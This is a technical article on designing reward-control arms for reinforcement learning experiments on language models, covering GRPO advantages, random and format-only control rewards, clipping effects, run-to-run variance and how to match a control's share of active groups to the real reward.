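# Statistical design of reward-control arms in reinforcement learning experiments on language models

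## What a reward-control arm tests and where the noise comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. To estimate what a particular kind of information in the reward adds, researchers train one copy of a language model on the reward they care about and another copy, under the same settings, on a reward that lacks that information. They then compare the two copies. Each condition with its own reward function is called an arm, and the condition without the information is the reward-control arm.

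Interest in these controls grew after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards improved one open mathematics model almost as much as rewards for correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable reward checkers, still treats the cause as an open question.

### One training step by hand

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check. The mathematics experiments in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) use a rule that returns 1 when the model's final answer equals the known answer and 0 otherwise, with no human judge or second model imitating one. For programming tasks, the checker runs the code against tests.

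The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step the training program takes a question and samples G responses to it from the current model. These responses form a group. The checker scores each of them, and the program turns the rewards r_1 to r_G into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's G rewards. The program then updates the model to make responses with positive advantages more probable and responses with negative advantages less probable, with a stronger update for advantages of greater magnitude. As Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, every token of a response shares one advantage, so the update does not single out the line where a solution went wrong.

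Suppose a model answers one question eight times and only responses 1 and 4 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Now keep the same eight responses and flip a fair coin for each instead, or give all of them a 1:

| Response | 1 (right) | 2 | 3 | 4 (right) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
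|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Coin-flip reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Constant reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin flips raise the probability of one correct answer and three wrong ones, and lower the probability of the other correct answer and the other three wrong ones. The model still changes, but in a direction unrelated to correctness.

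With the constant reward, every deviation from the mean is zero and so is the standard deviation. The formula therefore gives 0/0, and implementations set the advantages to zero. This also happens under real rewards when a question is so easy that every response is right or so hard that none is. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports uniform rewards in 234 of 600 groups (39%) in one GRPO run with groups of sixteen. Only groups whose rewards are not all equal, called active groups, contribute a reward-driven update.

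### Five control rewards

A control reward is more useful the more closely it matches the real reward in everything except the property being tested. Five designs cover most of the alternative explanations for a gain.

| Control reward | What a response must do to earn it | Rival explanation that a clear win over this arm excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing; a coin with fixed probability decides | Noisy updates on the model's own output are enough |
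| Constant | Nothing; every response gets the same | Other parts of the training loop produce the gain |
| Format-only | Put an answer in the required form, right or wrong | The model only learned to present answers so that the checker can read them |
| Length-only | Come close to a target length | The model only learned to write more, or less |
| Shuffled-reference | Match the correct answer to a different question | The checker and the stock of common answers are enough, without the link from question to answer |

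In their **random** reward arm, Shao and colleagues gave each response a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, 0.5 in their main experiments. They also tried format rewards, majority votes and wrong labels. Of all these, only the random reward gives advantages that are independent of what the model writes, according to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a newsletter post by a contributor to the study. Mao and colleagues make this property precise with a thought experiment in which replacing the answer checker with any other checker leaves the distribution of random-reward training runs unchanged. That holds only if correctness doesn't affect any other training decision, such as when to stop.

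When a fair coin assigns the rewards, all eight responses in a group get the same reward in only 2 cases out of 256, so nearly every group is active. With a real reward, far fewer groups are active on easy or hard questions. Careful designs therefore match the two arms on reward rate (the share of responses that receive a 1) and on variance within groups.

The **constant** arm gives every response the same reward, so all advantages are zero and only other influences can move the parameters, such as weight decay, a penalty for drifting from the starting model, or a bonus for varied output. If the training loop has none of these, the arm should leave the starting model unchanged, so one short run can test for bugs. Shao and colleagues ran the case where no response earns a reward and saw no change, as expected when all advantages are zero.

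The other terms can matter. The training code of Mao and colleagues includes a reference term that lowers the probability of the tokens the model has just sampled, regardless of reward. They set its coefficient to 0.01 in the random arm and 0 in the correct-answer arm, so the two arms differ in more than the reward, as they acknowledge. A constant-reward arm with the coefficient at 0.01 would have shown the effect of that term alone.

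In their **format-only** arm, Shao and colleagues rewarded any response with a non-empty boxed answer. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a symbolic mathematics library to check that the answer was a well-formed expression. Both rewards deliberately carry information about form, because the real reward carries it too. A checker cannot accept an answer that it cannot find. The arm's training signal tends to shrink as formatting improves. Xin and colleagues measured 87.3% correct formatting before training and 96.3% after format-only training. At the higher rate, about three quarters of groups of eight responses would have uniform rewards.

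**Length-only.** The length reward of Xin and colleagues depends on x, the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, and on a target p, by default 0.5:

- for x up to p, the reward is 1 − (1 − x/p)²;
- for x above p, it is 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))².

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at the target length, then falls to −1 at the length limit. The model received this reward in full only when the format was right, so the arm tests format and length together. A length-only control would drop the format condition.

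The shape of the curve matters a lot. When the same group added a reward that simply grew with length to the reward for correctness, the length limit cut off 52.9% of responses by step 54 and accuracy fell badly. Beating a control that damages the model this much is easy, so it provides little evidence for the reward being tested.

In a **shuffled-reference** arm, the experimenter permutes the answer key across the training questions and leaves the checker unchanged. The model can still increase its reward by giving readable answers or guessing common values, such as small whole numbers, but not by solving the question. The problem is that few responses match another question's answer, so almost all rewards are 0 and the arm approaches the constant-reward arm.

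*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) uses a related design that shuffles a Monte Carlo reward (one estimated by sampling) and leaves the reference answers unchanged. Other designs could copy its check, which measures how well each reward aligns with an estimate from separate samples. Alignment ranged from 0.969 to 1.000 for the intact reward and stayed near zero for the shuffled one, so the shuffle had removed the intended signal.

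Deliberately wrong rewards do not belong on this list. Replacing a reward r with 1 − r flips the sign of every advantage in the group but keeps its size, so the new reward contains exactly as much information about correctness as the original. That makes it a poor control, although it is an interesting treatment. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) nonetheless groups intentionally incorrect rewards with random and format-only ones, as signals decoupled from the quality of reasoning.

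### Better than the untrained model, or better than the control?

Many reports of successful training compare the final score with the score before training. This comparison establishes that the whole procedure helped on that benchmark. It leaves open which part of the procedure did so, and for a claim about rewards that is the part that matters. The gain over the untrained model splits exactly in two:

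(real arm − untrained) = (real arm − control arm) + (control arm − untrained)

A control arm can reproduce most of the gain from rewarding correct answers, as figures from Xin and colleagues show. They averaged accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 36.6% and reached 53.0% with rewards for correct answers and 51.6% with rewards for format alone. The control arm therefore reproduced 15.0 of the 16.4 points gained, leaving 1.4 as the possible contribution of correctness. For a Llama 3.1 8B model with extra mathematical training, the scores were 18.7%, 38.7% and 30.4%, leaving 8.3 of 20.0 points. These are single scores reported without a measure of spread, so they are not enough to tell whether the 1.4-point difference is more than noise, and the 8.3-point difference is only suggestive.

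The untrained model's score can also be a poor baseline. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of untrained Qwen models. Without the template, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as the trained versions, and they conclude that much of the apparent gain was adaptation to the template. Almost any training that adapts the model to the prompt will then look like progress. *Checking the Checkers* warns that benchmarks older than the model, whose questions may be in its original training data, can also make any reward look useful. A control arm shares the prompt, the benchmark and the original training data with the real arm, so these effects raise the scores of both.

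The logic of reward-control arms predates RLVR. Mao and colleagues trace it to work on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a property out of a model's internal states. A probe may succeed because the internal states encode the property or because the probe learned the task from its training labels. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the same probe on random labels and comparing its performance on the real and random labels.

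### What a measured score consists of

Training the same arm twice gives two different models, and testing the same model twice gives two different scores. A simple model keeps these apart. For one training run, tested on a fixed set of questions:

measured score = arm mean + training-seed effect + evaluation noise

A claim about rewards concerns the arm mean, which is the average true score over all the runs that the arm could have produced. The best run is not a substitute for this mean, because the highest score tends to rise as researchers add runs.

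The training-seed effect is the difference between one run's true score and the arm mean. The seed is the random number that fixes the order of the data, the sampled responses and the initial values of any new parameters. In a random-reward arm, it also fixes the coin flips that assign rewards, so run-to-run variance may differ between the two arms.

Evaluation noise arises because a model usually samples its answers. If it solves question q with probability p_q, its true score on n questions is the average of the p_q. With k sampled answers per question, the measured score (written avg@k) has variance

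(1 / n²k) × Σ p_q(1 − p_q)

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 questions, sampling one answer per question gives its measured accuracy a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Sampling 16 answers per question reduces this to 0.9 points.

It is tempting to conclude that enough sampling makes a single run conclusive. It does not, because all k answers come from the same trained weights and share the same seed effect. Write σ²_seed for the run-to-run variance and σ²_eval for the evaluation variance at k = 1. The average over S independent runs then has variance

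(σ²_seed + σ²_eval / k) / S

and k appears under only one of the two terms. Take a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the 200 questions above. One run with one answer per question has a standard error of 4.6 points. With 64 answers per question it is 3.03, and no amount of further sampling takes it below 3. Four runs with a single answer per question reach 2.3 from 800 answers in all, where the single run needed 12,800 to reach 3.03. Training runs cost far more than answers, of course, which is why researchers so often buy the wrong one.

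Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token, removes nearly all evaluation noise but not the variation between training seeds. Mao and colleagues tested greedily on 200 fixed arithmetic questions. The same starting checkpoint scored 20.5% in one batch of runs and 21.0% in another, a difference of one question. They also trained a different checkpoint, which started at 13.5%, with random rewards under eight seeds. Four of those runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, but the mean gain over all eight was only 26.8 points. They therefore treat training seeds, not questions, as their independent observations.

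The choice of questions adds a third uncertainty, which the statistical model above omits because it holds the questions fixed. A language model that always solves half of its 200 questions and never solves the rest has no evaluation noise, but its score would typically shift by about 3.5 points on a fresh draw of 200 from the same source. Comparing two arms on the same questions cancels much of this shift, since a hard set lowers both scores. It does not cancel the part that comes from questions on which one reward happens to help more than the other, so a result on a fixed benchmark is established only for that benchmark until someone repeats it on new questions.

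Designs can also mix the two sources of noise by accident. In an earlier study of 55 runs, Mao and colleagues used the training seed to select the evaluation questions as well, so the spread between seeds reflects differences in both training and the test. In their later experiments, they used the same questions for all runs, so the spread comes from training alone.

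## Theory of what random rewards do to a model

In the coin-flip example above, the rewards had nothing to do with correctness, yet the update made each of the eight responses either more or less likely. A training run repeats such an update hundreds of times. The raw updates cancel when averaged over all possible coin flips, but not in any single run. Some parts of the usual algorithm can keep them from cancelling exactly even on average.

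### The mean and spread of a random update

Write π_θ(Y | x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives response Y to question x. The gradient of its logarithm is the response's score vector (unrelated to a score on a test):

S = ∇_θ log π_θ(Y | x)

It has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. GRPO multiplies each response's score vector by its advantage and averages over the group. Before any clipping, the estimated gradient is therefore

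ĝ = (1/G) Σ A_i S_i

Mao and colleagues derive the mean and covariance of ĝ from three properties of random advantages. The advantages are independent of the responses, they sum to zero within a group, and they are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the responses does not change the joint distribution of the advantages.

To find the mean, we hold the responses fixed and average over the coin flips. The G advantages are exchangeable, so they all have the same expected value, which must be zero because they sum to zero. Every S_i therefore has an average weight of zero, and E[ĝ] = 0. This holds even if the coin is biased. If the coin is fair, swapping heads and tails reverses the sign of every advantage, so each possible update is as likely as its opposite.

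For the covariance, let a_G = E[A_i²] be the mean squared advantage, with uniform groups counting as zero. The advantages sum to zero, so multiplying that sum by A_i and taking expectations gives a_G + (G − 1) E[A_i A_j] = 0. Two different advantages in a group therefore have an expected product of −a_G / (G − 1). Expanding ĝĝᵀ with these values gives

E[ĝĝᵀ] = (a_G / G) × (E[SSᵀ] − E[S]E[S]ᵀ)

When the responses come from the model's own distribution, E[S] is zero, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever θ is. This leaves

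Cov(ĝ) = (a_G / G) × F, where F = E[SSᵀ]

F is the Fisher matrix. For a direction v in parameter space, vᵀFv is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of a sampled response changes as the parameters move along v. It is largest in the directions where a small parameter change alters the model's output most, so random updates are also largest in those directions. The same random reward therefore moves the parameters of two different starting models differently.

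With a fair coin, a_G = 1 − 2^(1−G), because a fraction 2^(1−G) of groups are uniform and every active group has a mean squared advantage of exactly 1. Other reward rates change how often groups are active. The factor a_G / G is 0.219 for groups of four and 0.124 for groups of eight, so at the same F, updates from groups of four have 1.76 times the variance of updates from groups of eight. Mao and colleagues warn that this ratio alone does not predict which group size gives higher final accuracy.

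F also depends on the question. A random-reward arm trained on different questions from the real arm is therefore a different control from one trained on the same questions, even if the random rewards are identical. In experiments with prompts made of random tokens, large gains appeared only when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

### How the average can change when the mean gradient is zero

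A mean gradient of zero suggests that random-reward training should not change average performance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues argue in a research note that all models earn the same expected random reward, so the true gradient of expected reward is zero and the training curve should be flat when averaged over seeds. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modeling noisy checkers. In its model, the drift in the share of wrong responses depends only on Youden's index J, the chance that a right response earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. J is 0 for a random reward, so there is no systematic drift toward right or wrong responses.

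Both arguments follow the average gradient and so leave out effects proportional to the square of the step size. Take any smooth measure of behaviour f(θ), such as the probability of a right answer, and a plain gradient step with learning rate η. Mao and colleagues expand the expected change as

E[f(θ + ηĝ) − f(θ)] = (η² / 2) × tr(∇²f × C) + o(η²)

where C is the covariance of ĝ, ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and o(η²) stands for terms that become negligible for small steps. The first-order term has vanished because ĝ averages to zero. The trace adds up the curvature of f, weighted by how much the updates vary in each direction. Where f curves upward, a lucky step gains more than the opposite step loses, so the average rises. Where it curves downward, the average falls.

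A model with one parameter makes the sizes concrete. Let it give the right answer with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and a wrong one otherwise. Then F = p(1 − p), the curvature of p is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), and the expected change in accuracy per step is

(η² / 2) × (a_G / G) × p²(1 − p)²(1 − 2p)

The average gain in accuracy per step is positive below 50% accuracy and negative above it. At p = 0.2, with groups of eight and η = 0.1, the average gain is about 0.001 percentage points per step and the standard deviation of a single step is 0.23 points. If both stayed constant for 500 steps, mean accuracy would rise by half a point and the standard deviation across runs would be 5 points. The mean gain grows in proportion to the number of steps and the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number, but after 500 steps the standard deviation is still ten times as large.

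In this toy model, it is therefore not unusual for a single random-reward run to end 8 points up or 8 points down. Either result provides little evidence about the mean of the arm.

Nobody can determine the sign of the drift in a real language model from the formula, because the sign depends on the curvature in millions of directions or more. Accuracy under greedy decoding also isn't smooth, since it jumps when the most likely token changes. Mao and colleagues therefore offer the expansion as an intuition, not as a formula for their accuracy changes.

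The software also departs from the plain gradient step. The raw gradient still averages to zero when the software samples only from the more likely tokens, or averages the loss over tokens so that response length affects it. But the update may not average to zero under AdamW, the usual optimizer, which combines each gradient with earlier ones and rescales the result. Weight decay and the reference term in the random arm also contribute to the update, and there is no reason to expect their contributions to average to zero.

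### What changing the answer checker can and cannot show

Mao and colleagues also prove, without using gradients, that swapping the answer checker doesn't change the distribution of random-reward training runs. The proof assumes that the starting model, the questions, the sampling randomness and the coin flips have the same joint distribution whichever checker is in use, and that no step of the training program uses the checker.

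The argument compares two training runs that use the same random draws but different checkers. Both runs start from the same parameters and see the same question, so they sample the same responses. They also receive the same coin-flip rewards, so they compute the same update. The models are therefore identical after one step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step. The result also holds with clipping, AdamW and the reference term, because none of these depends on correctness.

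Accuracy can still change. Suppose a second checker accepts exactly the responses that the first one rejects. By the theorem, the trained models are the same under both checkers, so a run that climbs from 20% to 60% by the first falls from 80% to 40% by the second. The model moved towards the first checker even though the coin flips that set its rewards didn't depend on either. An update rule can push a model consistently in one direction without using labels, and that direction may happen to raise accuracy on a given benchmark.

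The guarantee also covers only the training run. Researchers may have used labelled evaluations to choose the starting checkpoint or the settings, and Mao and colleagues used an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs to help choose their learning rate and reference coefficient. Picking the best of N finished runs adds information about correctness too. Mao and colleagues bound the information in that choice at log₂ N bits, or three bits for eight runs, but note that a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one. Reporting the mean over all seeds avoids this selection problem.

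The theorem also does not prove that the starting model already had the complete skill. Training without correctness feedback still exposes the model to questions and to its own responses, and it may learn to use the information in them better.

### Clipping as a source of systematic push

Shao and colleagues propose a specific mechanism by which GRPO could turn random rewards into a consistent push. GRPO borrows a safeguard called clipping from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each token, the program computes the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the model sampled the response. With a threshold ε, usually 0.2, the token's contribution to the objective is

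min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% likelier, its gradient is zero. The same happens once a token with a negative advantage has become more than 20% less likely.

Clipping can take effect only when ratios differ from 1, which happens mainly when the program makes several updates on the same batch of responses. Shao and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses at a time (16 for each of 64 questions) and made eight updates of 128 responses each. At the first update, all ratios are 1, so clipping does nothing. By the eighth, the model differs from the one that produced the responses, so the ratios can differ from 1.

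Under a random reward, positive and negative advantages carry equal total weight on average. They cancel as long as both are active, but outside the clipping range only one of them is:

| Ratio ρ | Gradient from positive advantages | Gradient from negative advantages | Average under random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the token's probability | Zero | Upward push |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises it | Lowers it | Zero |
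| Above 1.2 | Zero | Lowers it | Downward push |

The effect described so far only pulls each token back towards its earlier probability. The claim that it favours what the model already does depends on a difference between likely and unlikely tokens. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push never occurs. For a token with probability 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, so a small rise is enough to trigger the push. Shao and colleagues infer that clipping concentrates probability on behaviours learned in pretraining. They found that the average probability of sampled tokens rose during random-reward training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions and was right more often when it did, so strengthening this behaviour would raise its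 accuracy.

A model with only two possible answers, with probabilities of 85% and 15%, shows the asymmetry more exactly. The less likely answer reaches its upper limit at 18% and its lower limit at 12%. One-parameter gradient steps act on log-odds, where the upper limit is 0.22 away and the lower limit is 0.26 away. Random steps of equal size therefore reach the upper limit sooner, so the downward push on the unlikely answer acts more often than the upward push. At 50:50 the two distances are equal and the bias disappears.

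Oertell and colleagues tested much the same situation with a two-armed bandit, a problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two actions with uncertain payoffs. The two actions had the same average payoff. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, whereas REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, did not. They attribute the drift to heuristics in general, such as clipping and normalization. If the two actions have the same payoff distribution, the derivation above rules out division by the standard deviation as a source of bias in the raw gradient, because the standard deviation depends only on the rewards. Clipping is then the more likely cause. If the actions share only their average payoff, normalization could contribute too.

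The bandit experiment is good evidence that GRPO can produce a drift without language or reasoning. It does not establish how large that drift is in a language model.

### Whether the push is large enough to matter

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the effect of upper clipping is too small to explain the gains. They split the training objective into a raw term, which is its value without clipping, and the correction that upper clipping makes. They use settings based on those of Shao and colleagues: a response length of 4,096 tokens, a minimum token probability of one in a million, and clipping active on 0.1% of tokens. With these settings, the average magnitude of the raw term is at least 17 times that of the correction. The 0.1% comes from their measurements on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where clipping was never active on more than 0.2% of tokens.

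This bound is a weaker argument against drift than it appears, because it compares only magnitudes, and the raw gradient has a mean of zero under random rewards. Over N independent updates, a random term grows with √N, while a consistent term grows with N. A consistent term one seventeenth the size of the random term would therefore match it after about 290 (17²) updates, and a run of 300 training steps with eight updates each makes 2,400. The drift could still be negligible, since the true ratio of random to consistent terms may be far above 17 and the corrections may partly cancel each other. The bound also applies to the value of the objective, but the parameter updates depend on its gradient. Chen and colleagues also report training runs in which gains appeared without clipping, which are more direct evidence than the inequality.

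They do assign clipping an effect on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses. A common first-order approximation predicts no change in entropy under random rewards, because the advantages are uncorrelated with the responses' probabilities. Chen and colleagues calculate the second-order change for training without clipping and find that it is not zero. For a choice between two actions with probabilities β and 1 − β, its sign is opposite to that of

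1 + (1 − 2β) × log(β / (1 − β))

Expected entropy therefore falls when β is between 0.176 and 0.824 and rises when β is outside that range, where one action is more dominant. The one-parameter model above gives the same two thresholds when f is the entropy. So average behaviour can change under a reward that carries no information, even without clipping. When clipping is added to the analysis, it pushes entropy down.

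The two groups agree that clipping concentrates the model further on what it already favours, but they disagree about whether that concentration causes the gains. Chen and colleagues argue that it does not, because accuracy rose in some runs while entropy was rising. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Shao and colleagues still attribute the random-reward gains to clipping bias.

Removing clipping to test whether it causes the gains also changes other aspects of training. Shao and colleagues deleted it from the loss in some runs and found large differences between seeds, with occasional high scores. In other runs they made only one update per batch, which keeps the ratios at 1 so that clipping never takes effect, and performance stayed within a stable range. But those runs made one eighth as many updates. If the steps were the same size, that alone would shrink the spread of a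 random walk by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Fewer updates could therefore explain the stable performance, whether or not clipping introduces a bias.

Mao and colleagues made one update per group of four responses, so clipping should rarely have acted. They logged every step in which at least one token had a ratio outside 0.8 to 1.2:

| Experiments | Runs | Flagged steps | Runs with a flagged step |
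|---|---|---|---|
| Main scan of checkpoints | 636 | 519 of 318,000 | 155 |
| Tests of altered prompts | 152 | 492 of 76,000 | 112 |
| Two further model families | 80 | 46 of 40,000 | 21 |
| Earlier study | 55 | 0 of 27,500 | 0 |

Across the three newer sets, this comes to 1,057 of 434,000 steps, or about 0.24%. Ratios could leave the range at all because the program computed the old probabilities in evaluation mode and the new ones in training mode, and the two modes may give different values.

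The diagnostic ignores the sign of the advantage. When the ratio is 1.3, clipping changes the gradient only if the advantage is positive, so the count of flagged steps doesn't show how many updates clipping altered or by how much. A third of the newer runs (288 of 868) contain at least one flagged step, and the log is not enough to rule out an effect of clipping in those runs. In the earlier study, some runs gained without any flagged steps, so clipping is not necessary for a gain.

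The 0.24% from Mao and colleagues is a share of steps and the 0.1% from Chen and colleagues is a share of tokens, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In a batch of 128 responses with 500 tokens each, 0.1% is 64 tokens, so almost every update after the first on a batch could contain some clipped tokens. The results of Mao and colleagues therefore show that random rewards can raise accuracy where clipping is almost absent, but not that clipping was harmless in the runs of Shao and colleagues, which split each batch across eight successive updates.

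### Measuring the control's own change

Curvature, the optimizer, auxiliary loss terms and clipping can each give a random-reward arm a nonzero average change, and theory doesn't determine the sign or size of the total for a given language model. The experimenter has to measure it by training the random arm under several seeds and reporting the mean change from the starting model with its uncertainty. A constant-reward arm can't replace the random arm because it has no random gradient for clipping or curvature to act on.

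The real arm and the control should also share the optimizer, the clipping threshold and the number of updates per batch. A log of clipped tokens is more useful if it records the sign of the advantage. Even with these settings matched, subtracting the control's change from the real arm's removes these side effects only to the extent that they are equally strong in both. The second-order drift is proportional to a_G, and the clipping push is proportional to the average size of the advantages. Both shrink when more groups have uniform rewards, so a coin-flip reward that gives nearly every group mixed rewards can make these effects stronger in the control than in the real arm.

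## Matching a control arm to the real reward's rate and variance

Random-reward arms usually reward each response with probability 0.5. Wu and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both use this rate, regardless of how often the real arm gives a reward. Setting the probability to the real reward's overall rate gives both arms the same average reward, but rewards within each GRPO group can still vary by very different amounts. This difference matters because GRPO subtracts each group's mean, so the update depends on how rewards vary within groups and not on the average reward.

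### How many groups a coin keeps active

Suppose each response to a prompt earns a reward of 1 with probability p, independently of the others. All G responses earn it with probability p^G and none do with probability (1 − p)^G. The group is therefore active with probability

h(p) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the corresponding quantity for any reward as the share of prompts on which rewards vary within a group. When the program divides by the standard deviation, h(p) also equals a_G, the factor that scales the variance of random updates.

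The second derivative of h is −G(G − 1) × (p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)), which is negative, so h is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of h over several success rates is lower than h at their average, unless the rates are all equal. A single coin at the overall rate therefore gives more active groups, on average, than a real reward whose success rate differs between prompts.

The gap can be large. For example, with groups of eight, the model might solve half of its prompts 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. Its overall success rate is 50%, so the coin is fair.

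| Groups of eight | Real reward | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Active groups | 34% | 99% |
| Average size of a standardised advantage | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Average p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.25 |

The 34% figure is 1 − 0.95^8, and it is the same for both kinds of prompt because h(0.05) = h(0.95). The coin arm has nearly three times as many active groups as the real-reward arm. The average size of its advantages is also four times as large, and any effect of clipping scales with that size.

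The active groups also differ in how their rewards are split. Under the real reward, 83% of them contain one response whose reward differs from that of the other seven. That response gets an advantage of magnitude 2.65, and the others each get 0.38 with the opposite sign. Only 6% of the coin's active groups have this split.

Some programs do not divide by the standard deviation. *Checking the Checkers* lists Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops this step. The advantage is then just r_i minus the group mean, and its expected square is p(1 − p) × (G − 1)/G. The last factor is the same in both arms, so the comparison is 0.0475 against 0.25, a ratio of 5.3. An exact identity accounts for the difference:

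variance of the overall coin = average variance within prompts + variance of success rates between prompts

Here, the real reward's total variance of 0.25 is the sum of 0.0475 within prompts and 0.2025 between prompts. Subtracting the group mean removes the between-prompt part. The coin has the same total variance, but all of it lies within groups, where it drives updates.

One fix is to use the formula to set the coin's rate so that the control matches the real reward's share of active groups, regardless of the average reward. In the example, a coin that rewards each response with 5% probability on every prompt gives 34% active groups. In the GRPO run described earlier, 39% of the groups of sixteen had uniform rewards. A coin with a 5.7% rate would have matched that share, while a fair coin would have left almost no groups uniform.

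### What happened when the rate of the coin changed

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards given with probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001, plus a probability of 0 as a check. They report that every nonzero probability eventually raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, by 15 to 20 percentage points. After an initial period that resembled a random walk, accuracy rose sooner at some probabilities than at others.

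With sixteen responses per group, h is 99.7% for rates of 0.3 and 0.7 and above 99.99% for 0.5, so these three of the four nonzero rates are nearly the same treatment. Only the rate of 0.001 differs much, with an h of 1.6%, or about one active group per batch. At that rate, an average of one of the batch's 1,024 responses earns a reward, so the roughly 250 steps in the published figure contain about 250 rewarded responses.

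It is surprising that so few rewards would produce a similar gain, but the optimizer may explain part of it. AdamW divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so making every gradient ten times smaller leaves the steps almost unchanged. If these runs used AdamW, as most do, then having only 1.6% of groups active would still leave the steps much larger than 1.6% of their full size. The similar gain may also be due to chance, since the figure has only one curve per rate.

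The sweep is therefore a reason to interpret h cautiously. The formula shows that a badly matched coin changes the gradients, but not how much this changes the final accuracy. However, AdamW cannot cancel the whole mismatch. Weight decay and any reference penalty act on every step, so they have more influence relative to the reward when few groups are active. AdamW also can't fully cancel changes in the share of active groups that happen faster than its running average adjusts. Matching takes little work compared with a training run, so it makes sense to remove this uncertainty.

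### From one coin to exact counts

The table lists the ways to assign random rewards, ordered from the loosest match to the real reward to the tightest. All the designs except the single coin are derived from the formulas, not taken from published experiments.

| Control reward | What it matches | What it takes from the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| One coin at the overall rate | Average reward | One number |
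| One coin at the rate that solves h(p) for the observed share | Share of active groups | One number |
| A coin for each prompt | Expected share of active groups on each prompt | The difficulty of each prompt |
| Real rewards shuffled within each group | Number of rewards in every group | The difficulty of each prompt at each visit |
| Counts swapped between prompts, then placed at random | Spread of counts over the batch | The mix of difficulties in the batch |
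| Counts replayed from a real run | The real arm's counts throughout training | The real arm's progress on each prompt |

**A coin for each prompt.** The experimenter estimates the model's success rate on each prompt and uses it as the coin's rate. Given the prompt, the coin's reward does not depend on the response, so the raw gradient still averages to zero. The estimates need many samples. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, an estimate from only eight samples is zero about two thirds of the time, and the coin then never gives a reward. The average share of active groups is 24% when it should be 34%. With 64 samples it is 32%. The shortfall again arises because h is concave, so noise in the estimated rate always lowers its average.

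This design also weakens the guarantee Mao and colleagues proved for random rewards, that changing the answer checker leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. With a coin for each prompt, a different checker would give the coins different rates and so change that distribution. The rewards would still carry no information about which responses to a prompt were right.

Shuffling rewards within the group removes the need for estimates. The program samples G responses, counts the m that the real checker marks correct, and gives a reward of 1 to m responses picked at random. The group keeps exactly the same advantages as under the real reward, but they go to random responses. If two of eight responses are correct, the chance that the shuffle rewards exactly those two is 1 in 28.

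The raw gradient again averages to zero. Comparing the real arm with this one isolates the effect of information about which response was right. The shuffled rewards still carry information about prompt difficulty, because prompts that the model always or never solves produce no update in either arm.

A check for leaks in the shuffled reward should test whether right and wrong responses in the same group have the same average advantage. The routine check, which correlates reward with correctness, can mislead because the correlation is positive even when the update doesn't favour right answers. Within one prompt the correlation is 1/G, because a random shuffle returns a response's own reward one time in G. Pooled over all prompts in the example it is 0.83, because responses to easy prompts are both more often right and more often rewarded. Subtracting the group mean removes the correlation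 due to pooling. The rest cancels because a response that gets its own reward back leaves one fewer reward of that kind for the others in its group.

**Swapping counts between prompts.** The program can also remove the information about difficulty by swapping the counts among the prompts in a batch before it places the rewards at random. A prompt that the model never solves may then receive the count from a prompt it solves half the time. The batch keeps the same number of active groups and the same set of advantages. However, some updates now come from prompts that would have produced no update under the real reward, and random updates on different prompts change the parameters differently.

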